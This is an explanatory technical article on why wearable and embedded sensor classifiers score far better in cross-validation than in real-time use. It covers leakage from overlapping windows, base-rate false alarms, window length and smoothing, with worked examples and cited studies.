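# Why classifiers that score well in cross-validation make many errors in real time on a device

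## How a device classifies a sensor stream and how cross-validation scores it

Many small devices run a classifier, a program that assigns each short stretch of sensor data to one of a fixed set of classes. A smartwatch uses one to tell walking from cycling, a smart speaker uses one to detect its wake word, and a prosthetic hand uses one to choose a grip from the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. Developers train the classifier on labelled recordings and usually estimate its accuracy by cross-validation. They hold back part of the recordings, train the classifier on the rest, score it on the part they held back, and repeat with a different part each time. Scores above 90% are common, but the same classifier often makes many more errors when it runs on the device in real time.

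In *Electromyogram-Based Classification of Hand and Finger Gestures Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Lee, Min and Byun (2021) recorded muscle signals from ten men who each made ten hand gestures, and trained a neural network for each man. The networks averaged 94.0% accuracy on a tenth of the data held out from training. To estimate real-time performance, they then used the same recordings but trained on the first three rounds of every gesture and tested on the fourth, and the average fell to 61.6%. The second figure is a forecast of live performance, since nobody was controlling anything with the network. It is plausible because Lee and colleagues cite a live test by Abbaspour and colleagues, *Real-Time and Offline Evaluation of Myoelectric Pattern Recognition*, in which the same type of network dropped from 91.7% to 69.8%.

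Lee used the same recordings and the same kind of network for both figures but chose the training and test data differently. The way a device processes its signal helps explain why that choice can matter so much.

### From sensor readings to an alarm

A wristband designed to call for help when its wearer falls might contain an accelerometer that measures acceleration along three axes 50 times a second (50 Hz). A single reading is of little use, so the software collects readings in a buffer and divides the stream into windows. A window is the short stretch of data from which the classifier makes one decision. In *Too Good To Be True*, Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023) divided a public 50 Hz dataset, recorded by sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle, into windows of 2.56 seconds (128 readings) and started a new window every 64 readings. The time between the starts of successive windows is the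 stride, here 1.28 seconds. Because the stride is half the window length, the windows overlap and each reading belongs to two of them. A wristband using this layout would make about 2,800 decisions an hour.

Darvishi (2026), in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices*, describes this chain for microcontrollers, the small processors in such devices, and gives the size of a raw window as $N = f_s \cdot T \cdot C$, where $f_s$ is the sampling rate, $T$ is the window length and $C$ is the number of channels. For the wristband, that is 50 × 2.56 × 3 = 384 numbers, or 768 bytes at 16 bits each. The processor must also finish with each window within one stride, or the device loses readings or falls behind.

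Most small classifiers work on features, which are numbers computed from a window, such as its mean, rather than on the 384 raw numbers. Banos, Galvez and colleagues (2014), in *Window Size Impact in Human Activity Recognition*, used a typical set: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, the minimum, and the rate at which the signal crosses its own mean. Five features on three axes make 15 numbers. Some of them change when the wearer falls, since the impact raises the maximum and the mean shifts when the wrist comes to rest at a new angle to gravity. But these features discard the order of the readings, so a window played backwards would give the same 15 numbers. Larger networks learn their own features from the raw readings but need much more labelled data, as Haresamudram, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition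 using Wearables*.

The classifier uses the features to compute one score per class, say 0.86 for a fall, 0.09 for walking and 0.05 for sitting. The scores sum to one, though Darvishi warns against treating them as calibrated probabilities. The window counts as a fall if the fall score exceeds a threshold, for instance 0.8. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more falls but also mislabels more ordinary movement as falls.

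A single positive window is weak evidence, so the software usually smooths the decisions before acting on them. The wristband might require two positive windows in a row before it raises an alarm, and then ignore further positives for half a minute (a refractory interval). Smoothing removes isolated errors but delays the alarm. The wristband makes one decision per stride, so waiting for a second positive window adds at least 1.28 seconds. *NeuroEdge* (2026), on a gesture recogniser that runs on a microcontroller, gives this delay as the drawback of majority voting, a form of smoothing that uses the most common of several successive decisions.

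Cross-validation normally scores only the middle of this chain, the classifier's decisions on single windows, and leaves out the smoothing and the alarm.

### New windows, new people, later times

Suppose the wristband's developers have recordings from 20 volunteers. In random k-fold cross-validation, they pool everybody's windows, shuffle them, and split them into k equal parts, often ten. With ten parts, they train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The average score estimates how well the classifier labels new windows from people and sessions already in the training data. If windows overlap by half, about 99 in 100 test windows will share readings with a neighbour in the training set. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the training data and raises the score without improving the classifier.

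Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation estimates a classifier's accuracy on a new person. With 20 volunteers, the developers train on 19, test on the one left out, and repeat this until each volunteer has been left out once. With hundreds of volunteers the repeated training becomes slow, so Tello and colleagues suggest group k-fold, which puts several people into each part but never splits one person's data between parts. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Little objects that people differ so much that the estimate varies widely when a study has few of them. A developer with 20 volunteers should look at the 20 separate scores as well as their mean.

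In time-ordered validation, developers train a classifier only on data recorded before the test data, so the score estimates its accuracy at a later time. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a set of rules for testing epileptic seizure detectors, prescribes this method for detectors fitted to one patient. Developers first train the detector on at least five hours of the patient's recording, including at least one seizure, and test it on the next hour. They then add that hour to the training data, retrain the detector and test it on the following hour, repeating these steps until the recording ends.

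The right cross-validation scheme depends on how the device will be used. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the data the device will eventually classify. A detector for new users needs a test on people who are not in the training data, and a detector that follows one known person needs a test on that person's later data. A random split matches neither use, because it can train the classifier on data recorded from the same person both before and after the test data.

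Lee's two figures look less contradictory when we consider what each measures. The 94.0% is the score on new windows, and the 61.6% is the score on later ones. Those windows were only slightly later, since the fourth round of each gesture began ten seconds after the third and the electrodes stayed in place. Neither score shows how the classifier would perform on a new person, or with the strap in a different position the next morning. A change in strap position is one example of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use.

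### Counting errors in windows

Whatever the split, someone has to count the errors. Suppose a test on 1,000 windows gives these results:

| | Classifier: fall | Classifier: no fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fall | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The classifier finds 90 of the 100 fall windows, so its sensitivity is 90% and its false-negative rate, the share of fall windows it misses, is 10%. It labels 45 of the 900 windows without a fall as falls, so its false-positive rate is 5%. Precision is the share of windows labelled "fall" that contain one. The first column shows 135 windows with that label, 90 of them correct, so precision is 67%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 945 in 1,000, or 94.5%. Many studies also report the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision. It is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correctly labelled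 fall windows, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. Here it is 0.77.

The accuracy of 94.5% is largely due to the 900 negative windows. A classifier that never reported a fall would still reach 90%. Dan and colleagues leave accuracy out of their rules because ordinary brain activity is so much more common than seizures that nearly any detector scores very high. Precision also depends on the share of falls in the test set. That share, called the base rate, is one window in ten in this table. It is far smaller in daily life, so precision would be far lower there with the same two error rates.

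### Counting errors in events

The wearer does not care about windows. What matters is whether a fall brought help, and how often the wristband called for help without one. Event-level scoring therefore counts whole falls and whole alarms. Eight strides of the wristband cover about ten seconds. Suppose a fall takes up the third, fourth and fifth windows, and compare three possible outputs:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
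|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | – | – | fall | fall | fall | – | – | – |
| Output A | – | – | – | fall | fall | fall | – | – |
| Output B | – | – | fall | – | fall | – | – | fall |
| Output C | fall | fall | fall | fall | fall | fall | fall | fall |

A and B have the same accuracy per window, 75%. Each has two fall windows right, one missed, one false positive and four correct negatives. If each unbroken run of positive windows counts as one alarm, A gives a single, slightly late alarm for the fall, while B gives two alarms for the same fall and then a false one. With the smoothing rule from earlier, A triggers the alarm at the fifth window, but B doesn't report the fall because it never has two positives in a row.

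Ward, Lukowicz and Tröster (2005) made the same point in *A categorisation of performance errors in continuous context recognition*, using data from a workshop where a recogniser had to detect filing, grinding and similar tasks. They compared its real output with an artificial variant that had the same frame-by-frame accuracy, and counted 3 inserted events in the real output and 10 in the variant. In their terms, an insertion is a reported event where there was none, a deletion is a real event missing from the output, a merge is one reported event that spans several real ones, and a fragmentation is one real event broken into pieces, as in output B.

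Event counts can mislead too. Under the common any-overlap rule, an event counts as found if the output touches it anywhere. Output C is useless, with an accuracy of 37.5%, but by this rule it has perfect sensitivity and no false alarms. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) warns of this case for seizure detectors in newborns. The rule is also lenient towards B, because scorers do not usually count several detections within one event as false alarms, as *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (2017) notes. Tolerances also affect the score. Dan and colleagues merge seizures less than 90 seconds apart, which is reasonable for seizures but would merge all three of B's alarms into one correct detection. They call their parameters "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic" and recommend reporting both kinds of score.

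A system whose components are accurate can still score poorly on whole events. Qin and Timotijevic (2026), in *Online Hand Gesture Recognition Using 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, report over 98% accuracy for detecting a gesture in video and over 90% for naming it. On sequences of gestures, scored by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output, the best configuration reached 37.5%. That test used a different, homemade dataset, so the drop can't be attributed to the counting method alone. For occasional commands such as these, *A Framework and Call to Action for the Future Development* (2023) asks researchers to report missed gestures, accidental activations and response time as well as accuracy.

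### What prepared datasets leave out

To compute any of these scores, somebody must first turn the recordings into labelled windows. This preparation tends to remove things that the wristband will record every day.

The largest of them is the background class, which is everything in the stream that belongs to no target class. *Real-time Hand Gesture Detection and Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) notes that in real-time use no gesture is under way most of the time, and puts a small detector in front of the classifier to handle this. Researchers often remove much of the background from their data. Lee and colleagues recorded nine windows of rest for every window of a single gesture, and discarded most of the rest windows at random so that the network would learn the gestures properly. This is sensible for training, but a test on data balanced in the same way contains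 far less rest than a user's day. For the wristband, the background includes clapping, dropping into a chair, and taking the band off and tossing it on a table, and probably nobody has labelled any of that. *CAPTURE-24* (2024) is one exception, with some 2,560 hours of labelled wrist data from everyday life, divided into 922,199 ten-second windows, and 51 of its 151 participants set aside for testing.

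Banos and colleagues cut their windows from each activity separately, so their windows also contained no transitions between activities. In a continuous stream, every change of activity produces windows that contain the end of one activity and the start of the next, and these windows have no truly correct label. The usual convention, which *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019) follows, is to label a window with its most frequent activity. Under that convention, every 2.56-second window containing a one-second fall in the middle of a walk would be labeled as walking in the training data.

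Events in prepared datasets also tend to be well placed within their windows. Tello and colleagues describe a public collection of daily activities and falls whose makers cut a three-second window each time the signal peaked. A live wristband cuts windows at set times, so a fall may be split between two windows, with the impact at the very edge of one. One window still contains the maximum, but the mean and standard deviation change. Prepared recordings can also all have the same length. *Advancements in Tactile Hand Gesture Recognition for Enhanced Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) tried a method that required identical lengths. The method reached 98% offline but did so poorly in the first online trials that the researchers dropped it from the online evaluation.

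The device also has no future data. A researcher with a complete recording can filter it forwards and backwards, rescale it by its overall mean and standard deviation, or smooth each decision using the decisions before and after it. Tello and colleagues criticise a study whose description implies that it standardised the whole dataset before splitting it, which lets the test data affect how the training data are scaled. The wristband must wait for later windows before it can smooth with them, and it must rescale its signal with constants fixed during training or estimates from what it has recorded so far. If a cross-validation score relies on features computed from later readings, the device cannot compute those features when it has to decide.

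## What probability theory predicts about false alarms and short windows

In the table of 1,000 windows, the wristband's classifier had a false-positive rate of 5%. The wristband makes about 2,800 decisions an hour, nearly all of them on windows without a fall, so this rate produces about 140 false positives an hour, or one every 26 seconds. This would happen even if cross-validation had measured the rate perfectly. A developer can therefore calculate part of the gap between a good cross-validation score and poor real-time performance before anyone wears the device.

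### From error rates to alarms

The number of false alarms per hour is the number of negative decisions per hour times the false-positive rate. With a stride of $S$ seconds, a base rate $\pi$ and a false-positive rate $f$, that is

$$\text{false alarms per hour} = \frac{3600}{S}\,(1-\pi)\,f$$

if every false positive sets off an alarm. Precision depends on the same quantities and on the sensitivity $s$. Out of $N$ windows, $N\pi$ contain the target, and the classifier finds $sN\pi$ of them. The other $N(1-\pi)$ do not contain it, and the classifier mislabels $fN(1-\pi)$ of those. Precision is therefore

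$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. If 10 of those windows contain the target, the other 86,390 are negative, and a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 864 false alarms a day, or 36 an hour. A sensitivity of 95% produces 9.5 correct alarms a day. Precision is therefore 9.5 / 873.4, or about 1%, while accuracy over the whole day is 99%.

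Better sensitivity would hardly improve precision, which would still be about 1% if the detector found all 10 windows. Halving the false-positive rate would roughly double precision, to 2%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.011%, about one-ninetieth of its current value.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson considers a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. Sensitivity matters much less.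 At the stricter false-positive rate, cutting it from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson acknowledges assuming the base rate instead of measuring it, but the conclusion holds for any plausible base rate.

People will also tolerate only so many false alarms. In the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found no experiments on how many a security officer will accept, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

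Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would write more log records without attracting proportionally more intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) supports this prediction, reporting that false-positive rates fell about tenfold in nearly twenty years while the volume of data grew by a much larger factor. Shortening a wearable's stride creates the same problem, because halving the stride doubles the number of decisions without making the wearer fall more often.

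Even developers who know this argument can underestimate false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate tools. When its developers ran it to check for false positives, they got far more than they expected, and later traced the excess to the base rate. They recommend having human analysts review the alerts rather than lowering the false-positive rate much further, which would risk missing real attacks. This is sensible for a security team, but when a wristband calls an ambulance, no analyst has checked the alert first.

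The average number of false positives doesn't depend on whether the errors are spread out or come in bursts. Predicting it does require a false-positive rate measured on the same mix of background activity that the device will meet. Suppose a classifier mislabels 0.1% of quiet windows and 10% of windows with vigorous arm movement. If vigorous movement makes up 1% of the test data, the measured rate is about 0.2%. On a day when it makes up 10%, the same classifier has a rate of about 1.1%, and the wearer gets more than five times as many false alarms as the test rate would predict.

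### Why a balanced test hides the problem

On a test set of 500 positive and 500 negative windows, the same one-decision-a-second detector finds 475 of the positives and mislabels 5 of the negatives, so its precision is 99% and its accuracy is 97%. Its sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same as before, and only the base rate has changed, from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect in the prices of stock-index futures. Their detector flagged sudden price moves as signs of an official economic announcement, and they checked each flag against the official calendar. On days when the US central bank was known to make an announcement, every flag was correct. On first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had an announcement, 91% of flags were correct. On a set of days where only about 10% had an announcement, 18.3%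 of flags were correct, close to the 17.7% that the precision formula predicts.

That prediction used the sensitivity measured on the same low-base-rate days, a figure a developer would not have in advance. According to Huang and colleagues' counts, sensitivity also fell from 90% on the central bank's days to about 66% on the low-base-rate days. So the formula corrects for a new base rate, but the two error rates it uses can change too.

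Balanced tests are also a poor way to measure a low false-positive rate. Suppose the detector makes no errors on 500 negative windows. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on an error rate after $n$ trials without an error is about $3/n$, which here is 0.6%. That could still mean more than 500 false alarms a day. To show with the same confidence that the detector gives at most one false alarm a day, a developer would need about 260,000 negative windows without an error, or three full days of recording. Even this is an underestimate, because the rule assumes independent trials, and the windows in an hour of sitting at a desk are nearly identical.

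Which negative windows developers keep matters as well as how many. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020) warn in *Machine Learning (In) Security* that discarding examples to balance a dataset can remove a whole sub-class from some periods, so the data no longer match real conditions. For the wristband, that sub-class might be clapping or getting into a car. Sampled windows also don't preserve the time that passed between them, so a test on them cannot give false alarms per hour directly, as Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) point out for fall detectors in *costream*. A developer can estimate the number of false positives by multiplying the error rate by the number of decisions, but cannot tell whether 30 false positives would reach the wearer as 30 alarms or as one long one.

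### Why short windows make more errors

Developers like short windows because they let the device respond faster. However, short windows produce noisier features, contain too few cycles of a repeated motion, and usually require more decisions per hour.

A simple model shows how large the effect of noise can be. Suppose the classifier uses one feature, the mean of the readings in the window. Readings during the target activity are higher on average by $\Delta$, and in both classes individual readings scatter around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$, following a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The classifier puts its threshold halfway between the two averages. The mean of $n$ independent readings scatters with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the classifier is wrong when that scatter carries the mean more than $\Delta/2$ in the wrong direction. The probability of this is

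$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\Delta/\sigma = 0.5$ the classes overlap heavily, and a decision from a single reading would be wrong 40% of the time. With 10 independent readings a second and windows that do not overlap, an hour without any target gives these results:

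| Window | Readings | Error rate | Decisions per hour | False alarms per hour | Sensitivity if the threshold allows one false alarm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 | 21% | 3,600 | 773 | 0.4% |
| 4 s | 40 | 5.7% | 900 | 51 | 23% |
| 10 s | 100 | 0.6% | 360 | 2 | 91% |

Lengthening the window from 1 second to 10 seconds cuts false alarms by a factor of about 345, because the error rate falls 35-fold and the number of decisions falls tenfold.

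The last column is closer to a real design problem. A developer can always meet a limit of one false alarm a day by raising the threshold, but with 1-second windows the classifier would then miss nearly every event. The same classifier has an accuracy of 79% on a balanced test, which looks mediocre but not hopeless.

The number of decisions depends on the stride, not the window length. A device that classified a 10-second window every second would produce about 22 false positives an hour instead of 2, though many would come in runs because each window shares nine tenths of its readings with the next.

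The model's weakest assumption is that readings are independent. An arm that is moving left is probably still moving left a tenth of a second later. If neighbouring readings have a correlation $\gamma$, and correlation falls geometrically with the distance between readings, the variance of their mean grows by a factor of about $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, derives this factor for correlated votes, and it also applies to correlated readings. With $\gamma = 0.8$ the factor is 9, so the mean of the 100 readings in a 10-second window is only about as precise as the mean of 11 independent ones. The error rate is then 20% instead of 0.6%, and the device gives about 73 false alarms an hour. Sampling faster does not solve this, because readings taken closer together are also more alike.

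Other features are also noisier in short windows. The standard deviation calculated from 10 independent normal readings is typically off by about 22%, and from 100 readings by about 7%. Zero crossings are counted in whole numbers, and a 2 Hz movement crosses zero about four times in one second, so one crossing more or less changes the count by a quarter.

Short windows also make it hard to distinguish repeated movements with similar frequencies, and taking more readings per second would not help. Fourier analysis of a window of length $T$ can only separate frequencies at least about $1/T$ apart. In a 1-second window, the frequency components are at 1, 2, 3 Hz and so on, so two gaits at 1.6 and 2.1 steps per second largely blur together. Telling them apart takes a window of about two seconds.

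If the window is shorter than one cycle, its features also depend on where in the cycle it starts. A smooth back-and-forth movement of amplitude $A$ has a mean of zero over a full cycle, but over half a cycle the mean can be anywhere between $-0.64A$ and $+0.64A$, so two windows of the same activity can have very different features. Ibrahim, Alkanat and colleagues (2025), in *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming*, chose 3-second windows for a heart-monitoring patch so that each would span at least one full heartbeat even at low heart rates. *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 68.8% with 2-second windows to 82.2% with 10-second ones, and explains the rise partly by the longer windows containing complete cycles.

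### Why longer windows also fail

The model so far applies to targets that fill the whole window, but a fall lasts about a second. In a 10-second window, one second of target raises the mean by only $\Delta/10$, far below the threshold of $\Delta/2$. With the same numbers as before, the classifier detects a perfectly aligned 1-second event 79% of the time with a 1-second window, 21% of the time with a 4-second window, and 2% of the time with the 10-second window that looked best in the table.

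Lowering the threshold recovers only some of the loss. Once the window is longer than the event, the event's effect on the mean shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, while the noise shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls as the window grows. In this model the best window is as long as the event, which means no single window length is best for a device that has to recognise both a fall and an hour's walk.

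Some features, such as the maximum, don't dilute like this. The maximum is the same whether the impact fills a tenth of the window or all of it. But ten seconds of ordinary movement are more likely to include a knock against a door frame than a shorter window is, so lengthening the window makes the background look more like a fall.

Longer windows are also more likely to mix two activities. If each activity lasts much longer than the window, the share of mixed windows is roughly the window length divided by the average length of an activity. In smart-home recordings, *MARAuder's Map* (2025) found that 17% of windows covered more than one activity at a window size of 20, and around 44% at a size of 80. If changes of activity were scattered at random, the share would have risen to about 53%. The observed share is lower, perhaps because a few very long activities, such as sleep, supply many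 unmixed windows. In *LastAct* (2026), 86–88% of the test windows are mixed, but the researchers built those windows around changes of activity, so the figure does not estimate the share in a continuous stream.

A longer window also adds delay, because after the user changes activity it still holds readings from the old one. For a feature that averages the window, with a threshold halfway between the classes, the decision should flip once about half the window is new. *Man-Machine Interface System for Neuromuscular Training and Evaluation* reports a direct test that joined fragments of real muscle recordings, so that the time of each change was known exactly, and measured how late the classifier followed. A 750 ms window gave an average delay of 293 ms, somewhat less than the 375 ms that the half-window rule predicts.

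How much delay is acceptable depends on the device. Two or three seconds make little difference to a call for help after a fall, but they would make a prosthetic hand unusable. The 293 ms figure comes from a study that used 300 ms as the limit for real-time control. Farrell and Weir (2008) set a stricter limit in *Analysis Window Induced Controller Delay for Multifunctional Prostheses*. Citing their own earlier study, they say that a prosthesis controller should spend no more than 100 ms collecting and analysing the signal. *Real-Time and Offline Evaluation of Myoelectric Pattern Recognition* recommends windows of 150 to 250 ms for the same kind of signal. All of these windows are far shorter than those in the table, which is possible only because muscle signals carry more information per second than the model's ten weak readings.

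### What smoothing can and cannot repair

Developers often smooth over several short windows to combine the quick response of a short window with the lower error rate of a long one. If the errors are independent, this greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose 5% of negative windows are false positives and the device raises an alarm only after three positive windows in a row. The probability that three given negative windows are all wrong is then $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%. At one decision a second, the device would raise about one false alarm every two hours instead of 180 an hour.

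The calculation holds if false positives come from random sensor noise, because the noise in each window is independent of the noise in the last. But a false positive can also come from a movement that continues into the next window, such as beating a carpet. When one disturbance spans all three windows, the rule removes hardly any false positives.

Overlap makes this worse, because a single jolt can appear in several windows. On the wristband, every jolt falls into two successive windows, so requiring two positives in a row offers little protection against jolts. With windows of length $T$ and stride $S$, a rule must require more than $T/S$ positives in a row to ensure that they don't all come from the same instant.

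Most real streams probably fall between independent errors and one long disturbance. Suppose that 5% of windows are still false positives, but that each one has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The 180 false positives an hour then come in 36 runs averaging five windows. About 64% of the runs reach three windows, so the smoothed device gives 23 false alarms an hour. That is far fewer than 180, but about fifty times as many as independent errors would give. Clustering also varies between classifiers. Aderinola and colleagues ran five classifiers on the same recordings, merged alarms less than a minute apart, and counted between 1.09 and 6.07 false-positive windows per false alarm. The same smoothing rule would have quite different effects on the classifiers at either end of that range.

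Similar mathematics applies to majority voting. Zhu studied votes among classifiers rather than successive windows, but the variance formulas apply to both. If the correlation between two votes fades with the distance between them, as with a passing disturbance, adding votes still helps, but more slowly. If every pair of votes has the same correlation $\lambda$, the formulas imply that no number of votes can be worth more than $1/\lambda$ independent ones. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a thousand votes are worth about five independent ones. A loose strap or an unusual wearer could produce this kind of correlation, since it affects every window of the day. The 2025 textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* notes that when errors are correlated, a vote can be wrong more often than its average member, though never more than twice as often.

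*Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* (Shinde, Shete and Mehendale, 2026) measured how much voting reduces errors. The study recorded forearm muscle signals from 13 people making three gestures, and compared single-window decisions with a vote over five windows. Voting reduced the share of wrong commands from 19.8% to 9.4%. If errors had been independent between windows and equally common for everyone, it would have fallen to about 5.6%. Some of the gap between 5.6% and 9.4% arises because error rates ranged from 8% to 37% across people, and voting helps least where errors are most common. Repeating the calculation for each person and averaging the results gives 7.7%. The rest of the gap is probably due to errors that persisted from one window to the next.

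Shinde and colleagues also tried votes of different lengths, after adding a filter that withheld uncertain decisions. The third column gives what a majority vote would leave if the 8.6% of errors that passed the filter were independent and equally common in everyone:

| Windows in the vote | Wrong commands, measured | Wrong commands, if independent | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 1.14 s |
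| 3 | 6.8% | 2.1% | 1.50 s |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.6% | 1.95 s |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.15% | 2.49 s |
| 9 | 3.5% | 0.04% | 3.03 s |

The measured errors level off, but the delay keeps growing by about a quarter of a second for each added window. Shinde and colleagues give the worst-case delay as $W + (D-1)S + t$, where $W$ is the window length, $D$ the number of windows in the vote, $S$ the stride and $t$ the processing time. With five windows of 0.6 seconds and a stride of 0.4 seconds, the worst-case delay is 2.2 seconds plus processing time. The formula omits the wait for a decision certain enough to pass the filter, which is why even a single window took a median of 1.14 seconds.

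Smoothing also makes the device miss real events. Suppose errors are independent, each window of a fall has a 90% chance of a correct label, and the device waits for three positives in a row. A fall that covers only two windows can't set off the alarm unless there is a false positive right before or after it. The device detects 73% of falls that cover exactly three windows and 87% of those that cover five. Requiring only two positives out of three would detect 97% of falls that fill all three windows, but would reduce a 5% false-positive rate only to 0.7%.

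Voting over more windows makes detection worse if the classifier is weak. Zhu shows that a large majority vote improves on its members only if they label more than half of the positives correctly. Below that, the vote tends toward labeling everything negative as it grows. A classifier that catches 40% of the windows in each event might find most events if one positive window were enough, but a long majority vote would miss nearly all of them.

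Ibrahim and colleagues suggest choosing the number of votes so that the votes times the stride roughly equals the duration of the shortest event of interest. For their heart patch, which has a one-second stride, this gives 5 to 10 windows. For a one-second fall and the wristband's 1.28-second stride, the rule gives a single window, which means no smoothing.

There is also a theoretical limit on how fast any smoothing rule can be. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with noticing a change in a stream as early as possible. As *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains, the usual aim is to keep the average time to a false alarm above a chosen level and, within that limit, to minimise the delay. The standard method, CUSUM, computes for each new reading the logarithm of how much more probable the reading is under the event than under the background. It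 adds these values up, returns to zero whenever the sum turns negative, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the method's average delay, in readings, as approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D}$$

where $\gamma$ now stands for the average number of readings before a false alarm and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. For large $\gamma$, no method has a shorter worst-case delay to this approximation.

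In the Gaussian example, $D$ is $(\Delta/\sigma)^2/2$, or 0.125 per reading. At ten readings a second, limiting false alarms to one an hour delays detection by about 8 seconds, and limiting them to one a day delays it by about 11. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making them 24 times rarer adds less than three seconds. That extra delay is worthwhile for an activity that lasts minutes, but a one-second fall with a signal this weak would end long before the sum reached the threshold.

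The formula assumes independent readings, known distributions for both the event and the background, and a change that lasts. A wristband's background has no single distribution, because the wearer switches between activities such as sleeping, typing and running. If running resembles the event more than it resembles the assumed background, the sum climbs steadily while the wearer runs, and the device gives false alarms much more often than the formula predicts.

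## Scoring the same recordings with different cross-validation splits

Developers usually calculate false alarms and precision using the false-positive rate from cross-validation. If the split leaks, that rate is too low, and so is the calculated number of false alarms. Several research groups have estimated the size of this error by scoring the same recordings more than once with the same classifier and features, changing only which windows they train and test on.

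### How a held-out window leaks into the training data

Suppose three successive windows come from a recording of someone walking with the wristband on, and each overlaps the next by half. If we divide the stretch they cover into four equal pieces, A to D, the first window contains A and B, the second B and C, and the third C and D. Random k-fold cross-validation might hold out the second window for testing and leave the other two in the training data. Every reading in the test window then also appears in the training data, B in the first window and C in the third, and both of those windows are labeled "walking".

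The features of the test window differ from those of its neighbours, but they are unusually close. Take the mean as an example. If readings scatter independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared difference between the means of two windows of $n$ readings from the same activity averages

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the share of readings that the two windows have in common. An overlap of half therefore halves the squared difference. With 5-second windows that start every 0.2 seconds, neighbours share 96% of their readings, and the squared difference drops to 4% of its value for unrelated windows.

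How much a classifier gains from having a test window's neighbours in the training data depends on how much detail it keeps from that data. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training window and gives a new window the most common label among the k most similar ones. With k = 3, the windows just before and just after the test window can outvote the third, so the classifier in effect copies their label. A decision tree divides the training windows with a series of yes/no tests on their features. A tree grown to full depth keeps dividing them until each branch holds a single activity, and it can create a small region around two neighbouring windows. For each activity, a nearest-centroid classifier keeps only the average features, and naive Bayes usually keeps an average and a spread for each feature. Two more windows among hundreds hardly change these values, so these classifiers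 gain little.

Leakage remains even if the windows do not overlap. Three back-to-back windows of walking come from the same person, with the strap at the same angle, walking at the same speed on the same floor. The angle, speed and floor may all differ for another person, or for the same person the next morning. The middle window is therefore still likely to match the windows on either side of it best.

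*Let's (not) stick together* (Hammerla and Plötz, 2015) showed that random cross-validation gives biased scores in activity recognition because it assumes independent windows, and adjacent windows are not independent. Hammerla and Plötz designed a split to avoid this bias and tried it on two datasets. Scores dropped significantly across a variety of features and classifiers. Long, repetitive activities lost the most, which is consistent with the bias, since a minute of walking cut into quarter-second windows gives 240 near-copies of the same movement. The paper also showed that a score on known users should not be treated as the best a classifier can achieve, as researchers often do, when it comes from random folds.

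### Fitness exercises scored by window and by person

In the best-known experiment on window length, Banos and colleagues scored four classifiers with random ten-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times. They used recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises with nine sensors on their bodies, and cut the acceleration data into non-overlapping windows of 0.25 to 7 seconds. The nearest-neighbour classifier did best, especially with the shortest windows, where its F1 score was close to 1 at 0.25 to 0.5 seconds. Its score declined steadily beyond 2 or 3 seconds, by as much as 15% at 7 seconds. Banos and colleagues concluded that larger windows do not necessarily give better recognition, and recommended 1 to 2 seconds as the best compromise across classifiers.

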